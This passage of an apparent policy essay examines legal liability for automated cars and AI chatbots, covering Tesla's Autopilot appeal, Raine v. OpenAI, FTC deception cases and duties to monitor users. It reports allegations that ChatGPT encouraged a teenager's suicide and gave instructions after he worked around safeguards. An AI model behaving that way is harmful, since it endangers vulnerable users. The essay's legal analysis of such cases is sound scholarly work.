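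The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, argues that Florida law judges a car by the technology of its day. It says that none of the three features was standard in 2019, so ordinary buyers would not have expected them, and that braking for objects outside the lane might have made cars stop for phantom hazards and get hit from behind. The brief also argues that Tesla had no duty to warn drivers of the obvious danger of not looking at the road, and that huge verdicts act as an "innovation tax" on companies that add safety features.

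The phantom-braking argument is good, but it doesn't apply to geofencing. General Motors had sold a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped motorways and monitored the driver with a camera. Common practice also doesn't always settle what is reasonable. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which an American court blamed a tugboat's owner for not fitting a working radio because one cost little compared with the cargo lost, even though most tugs didn't have one.

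Tesla has the stronger argument about what caused the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and people driving without Autopilot also drop their phones. The argument for geofencing works only if McGee would have kept his eyes on the road without Autopilot. The jury had grounds to believe he would have, but nobody can test it.

The appeal court could also leave the finding of fault in place and cut the award. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked it to reverse the verdict or else limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million.

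### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Courthouse News' *'Suicide coach'* (2025) reports their allegation that the chatbot, which Adam had first used for homework, encouraged him and gave him instructions. They also allege that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If so, OpenAI could have enforced its limit on self-harm, much as Tesla's software could already identify the type of road.

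OpenAI answered in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused the death and saying the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. In the filing, quoted by Futurism, it also argued that his own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm. The terms then in force required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited anyone from bypassing the safeguards. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI also relied on its policies' ban on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

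A claim like this can succeed even if the user broke the terms. In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Lesser misuse can reduce the damages, as McGee's did. OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it could not foresee a use it had specifically banned. It can more plausibly argue that it took reasonable steps and that Adam worked around them.

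A ban on self-harm also differs from a motorway limit in whom it protects. A driver who takes Autopilot onto a country road endangers other people, so it seems fair for the driver to share the blame. The self-harm ban is meant to protect the user, such as a suicidal teenager. In October 2025 OpenAI worded the ban to cover the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide, which is a much better fit for someone who encourages others than for someone asking for help.

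No court has yet decided how much the terms count. In February 2026 a judge grouped Raine with similar suits in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists them. The latest order is procedural. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

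The court may first have to decide whether ChatGPT is a "product", because strict product liability applies only to products. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains that an earlier court let such a claim proceed against the maker of a chatbot app. A California judge decided that social media platforms are not products but allowed negligence claims. The Raines have pleaded both strict liability and negligence, so their case could still go to trial if the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

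### What a company may call its product

In July 2022 California's motor vehicle department accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both names referred to Level 2 features, which a driver had to supervise. Tesla pointed to its warnings, claimed a free speech right to use the names, and argued that the department had known about them for years without objecting. The department replied that a disclaimer that contradicts a product's name does not stop the name from being misleading.

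An administrative judge agreed with the department in late 2025 and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department accepted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing first. In February 2026 Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping the name "Autopilot" from its marketing in California.

Tesla kept the name through the federal recall, but the threat of a month without sales made the company give it up. The case took three and a half years, however, and people who had bought the feature received no money from it. It also didn't restrict any car to suitable roads.

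Britain's Automated Vehicles Act creates two marketing offences. Ministers can reserve terms for vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves, and a company commits the first offence if it uses a reserved term to sell any other vehicle. The government has considered reserving terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless". A company commits the second offence if its marketing is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, whatever words it uses.

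A list of reserved terms is easy to apply to vehicles because a vehicle either is authorised or isn't. No authority approves AI models for tutoring or for ranking job candidates, so a law that reserved the phrase "hiring assistant" for approved products would have none to apply it to. The offence of confusing people would transfer to AI models more easily, although a court would still need evidence of what the model could do.

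### How privacy policies became promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that any particular customer read the statement.

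In the 1990s no general American law required a website to publish a privacy policy, but many companies published one to reassure visitors. In 1998 the FTC accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of giving away members' information without permission after promising not to. The FTC treated the privacy statement as it would a false claim in an advert. GeoCities settled without admitting to breaking the law.

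Later cases followed much the same course. The agency compares what a company wrote with what it did and alleges deception, and the company usually signs a settlement that binds it for up to 20 years. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek penalties if the company breaks the settlement. Facebook settled in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking that settlement.

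The FTC has applied the same law to claims about AI. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that Workado had trained the tool only on academic writing and that the tool was right just 53% of the time on general text. The alleged conduct resembles advertising an automated car for a wider domain than the one it was tested in.

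A usage policy is harder to treat as a promise than a privacy policy, because it mostly restricts what customers may do, rather than describing what the company will do with people's data. A company that writes "You may not use this model to reject job applicants without human review" is not promising that no customer will do so.

But developers also describe their own conduct, and the FTC could hold them to those descriptions. OpenAI used the words "monitor and enforce" in its October 2025 policy, and X claimed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation while Grok was producing sexualised images. If a company had no working system behind such words, they would be false in the same way as GeoCities's promise. In a close precedent, NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, agreed in 2024 to pay $5 million after the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney accused it of,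 among other things, falsely claiming that AI filtered out bullying.

For now, the FTC is more reluctant to hold a developer responsible for harmful uses of its product than for false claims about it. In 2024 the agency acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate detailed customer reviews from very little input, arguing that customers could use it to deceive shoppers. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency cancelled the resulting order, saying it burdened innovation.

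State governments are testing a broader theory. On 14 October 2026 eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states say a façade of safety included an unfulfilled pledge to spend a larger share of computing power on safety research and the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+. An age rating is a short scope claim because it tells parents who the app is suitable for. If the states win on that point, other developers will need evidence to defend their age ratings.

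### Banning a use and selling it anyway

Suppose 2,000 employers each pay a developer $1,000 a year for a chatbot they use to rank job applicants. Careless ranking causes an average of $500 of harm per employer, or $1 million in total. The developer could spend $300,000 to add a tool that makes reviewers check each ranking, which would halve the harm. These figures are invented and ignore the cost of running the chatbot. The table shows how much the developer would keep if injured applicants always sued and won.

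| What the developer does | If a ban excuses it | If it pays for foreseeable misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Allows hiring | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Allows hiring and adds the tool | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Bans hiring but doesn't enforce the ban | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Bans hiring and enforces the ban | $0 | $0 |

If banning use in hiring frees the developer from liability, the developer does best by declaring the ban and continuing to take employers' money. It has no reason to buy the tool, and applicants bear the whole $1 million loss. If the developer has to pay for foreseeable misuse, it gains nothing from an unenforced ban, and the tool is worth buying. Enforcing the ban becomes its best choice only if the harm is large. If the harm were $2,000 per employer, the developer would lose $300,000 even with the tool.

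Dividing the blame, as the jury did in Benavides, weakens this effect. The tool costs $300,000 and prevents $500,000 of harm, but a developer that pays for a third of the harm would save only about $167,000 by buying it, so it would not buy it. Employers who had to pay the other two thirds might ask for the tool and help pay for it. Otherwise punitive damages can make up the difference, which is one argument for allowing them when a company ignores repeated warnings.

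The EU is moving further towards liability for foreseeable misuse. Its new product liability rules apply to products sold after 9 December 2026 and explicitly cover software. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, and a company cannot use its terms to exclude liability to an injured person. But the rules cover harms such as death, injury and damaged property, so a rejected job applicant would have to rely on other laws.

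Liability for foreseeable misuse also has drawbacks for users. Developers will raise prices to cover the expense, so careful customers will partly pay for careless ones. Developers may also make models refuse more. A novelist writing about suicide or a nurse asking about overdoses could lose useful answers because a court held a developer responsible for someone else's conversation. In hiring, the deterrent may be much weaker than it appears in the table, because rejected applicants rarely learn that a chatbot ranked them.

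### Promising as little as possible

Strict enforcement of promises tempts developers to make vaguer ones. A developer that writes "we investigate every report of unreviewed hiring decisions within two days" can be caught missing the deadline, while a rival that writes "we may take action where appropriate" has promised almost nothing. If the law punishes only false statements, the rival takes less legal risk, and its customers know less about what it will do.

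Minimum content rules can counter this by making silence unlawful. SB 53 does so weakly, since a developer can comply with a vague sentence about intended uses. A stronger rule could name high-stakes uses, such as hiring and medical advice, and require the developer to state whether it allows each one, what tests it has done and how it looks for breaches. "We have not tested this" should be an acceptable answer. An employer could still learn a good deal from it, and small developers would otherwise have to pay for tests of uses they don't sell.

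Detailed promises create paperwork and, in some fields, security risks. A developer that explains exactly how it detects attempts to design weapons also helps people evade detection, so it would need to give regulators some details in private. Detailed promises also delay changes to safeguards that aren't working.

Governments could also reward developers for making claims that outsiders can check. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1957 American law that caps what the nuclear industry pays after an accident, and suggest a similar cap for AI developers that get their safety practices certified. A cap would give companies a reason to document more than the minimum, but if the damage from a disaster exceeded it, victims would go partly uncompensated unless the government paid.

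### A duty to enforce

A third kind of rule would require developers to look for breaches of their limits and act on them. Several lawsuits now depend on how much a developer knew. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families sued OpenAI for not reporting the shooter to the authorities. They say her account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). In a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

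If courts base liability on what a developer knew, a developer that flags an account takes on more risk than one that never monitors its users. OpenAI raised the same problem when it objected to the EU's 2022 draft, under which a company could lose its exemption by studying misuse. Courts could instead ask what reasonable monitoring would have found, so that a developer could not escape responsibility by choosing not to monitor.

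Courts can also order a company to block one user. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge required OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended for about three weeks while the court considered a longer order, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Such an order affects few innocent users, but the victim must already know who is misusing the model, and the blocked user could try to open another account.

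A general duty affects everyone, because developers would read more private conversations and many people might stop asking about depression or abuse if they thought the police might hear of it. A developer that reported every alarm from a filter like the one in the earlier example to the police would report about ten innocent people for each real case. A duty to have a trained person review the most serious alarms, and to report only credible threats to life, would cause far fewer false reports. It would also miss some people who go on to kill, and a court would then have to decide whether the reviewer's mistake was reasonable.
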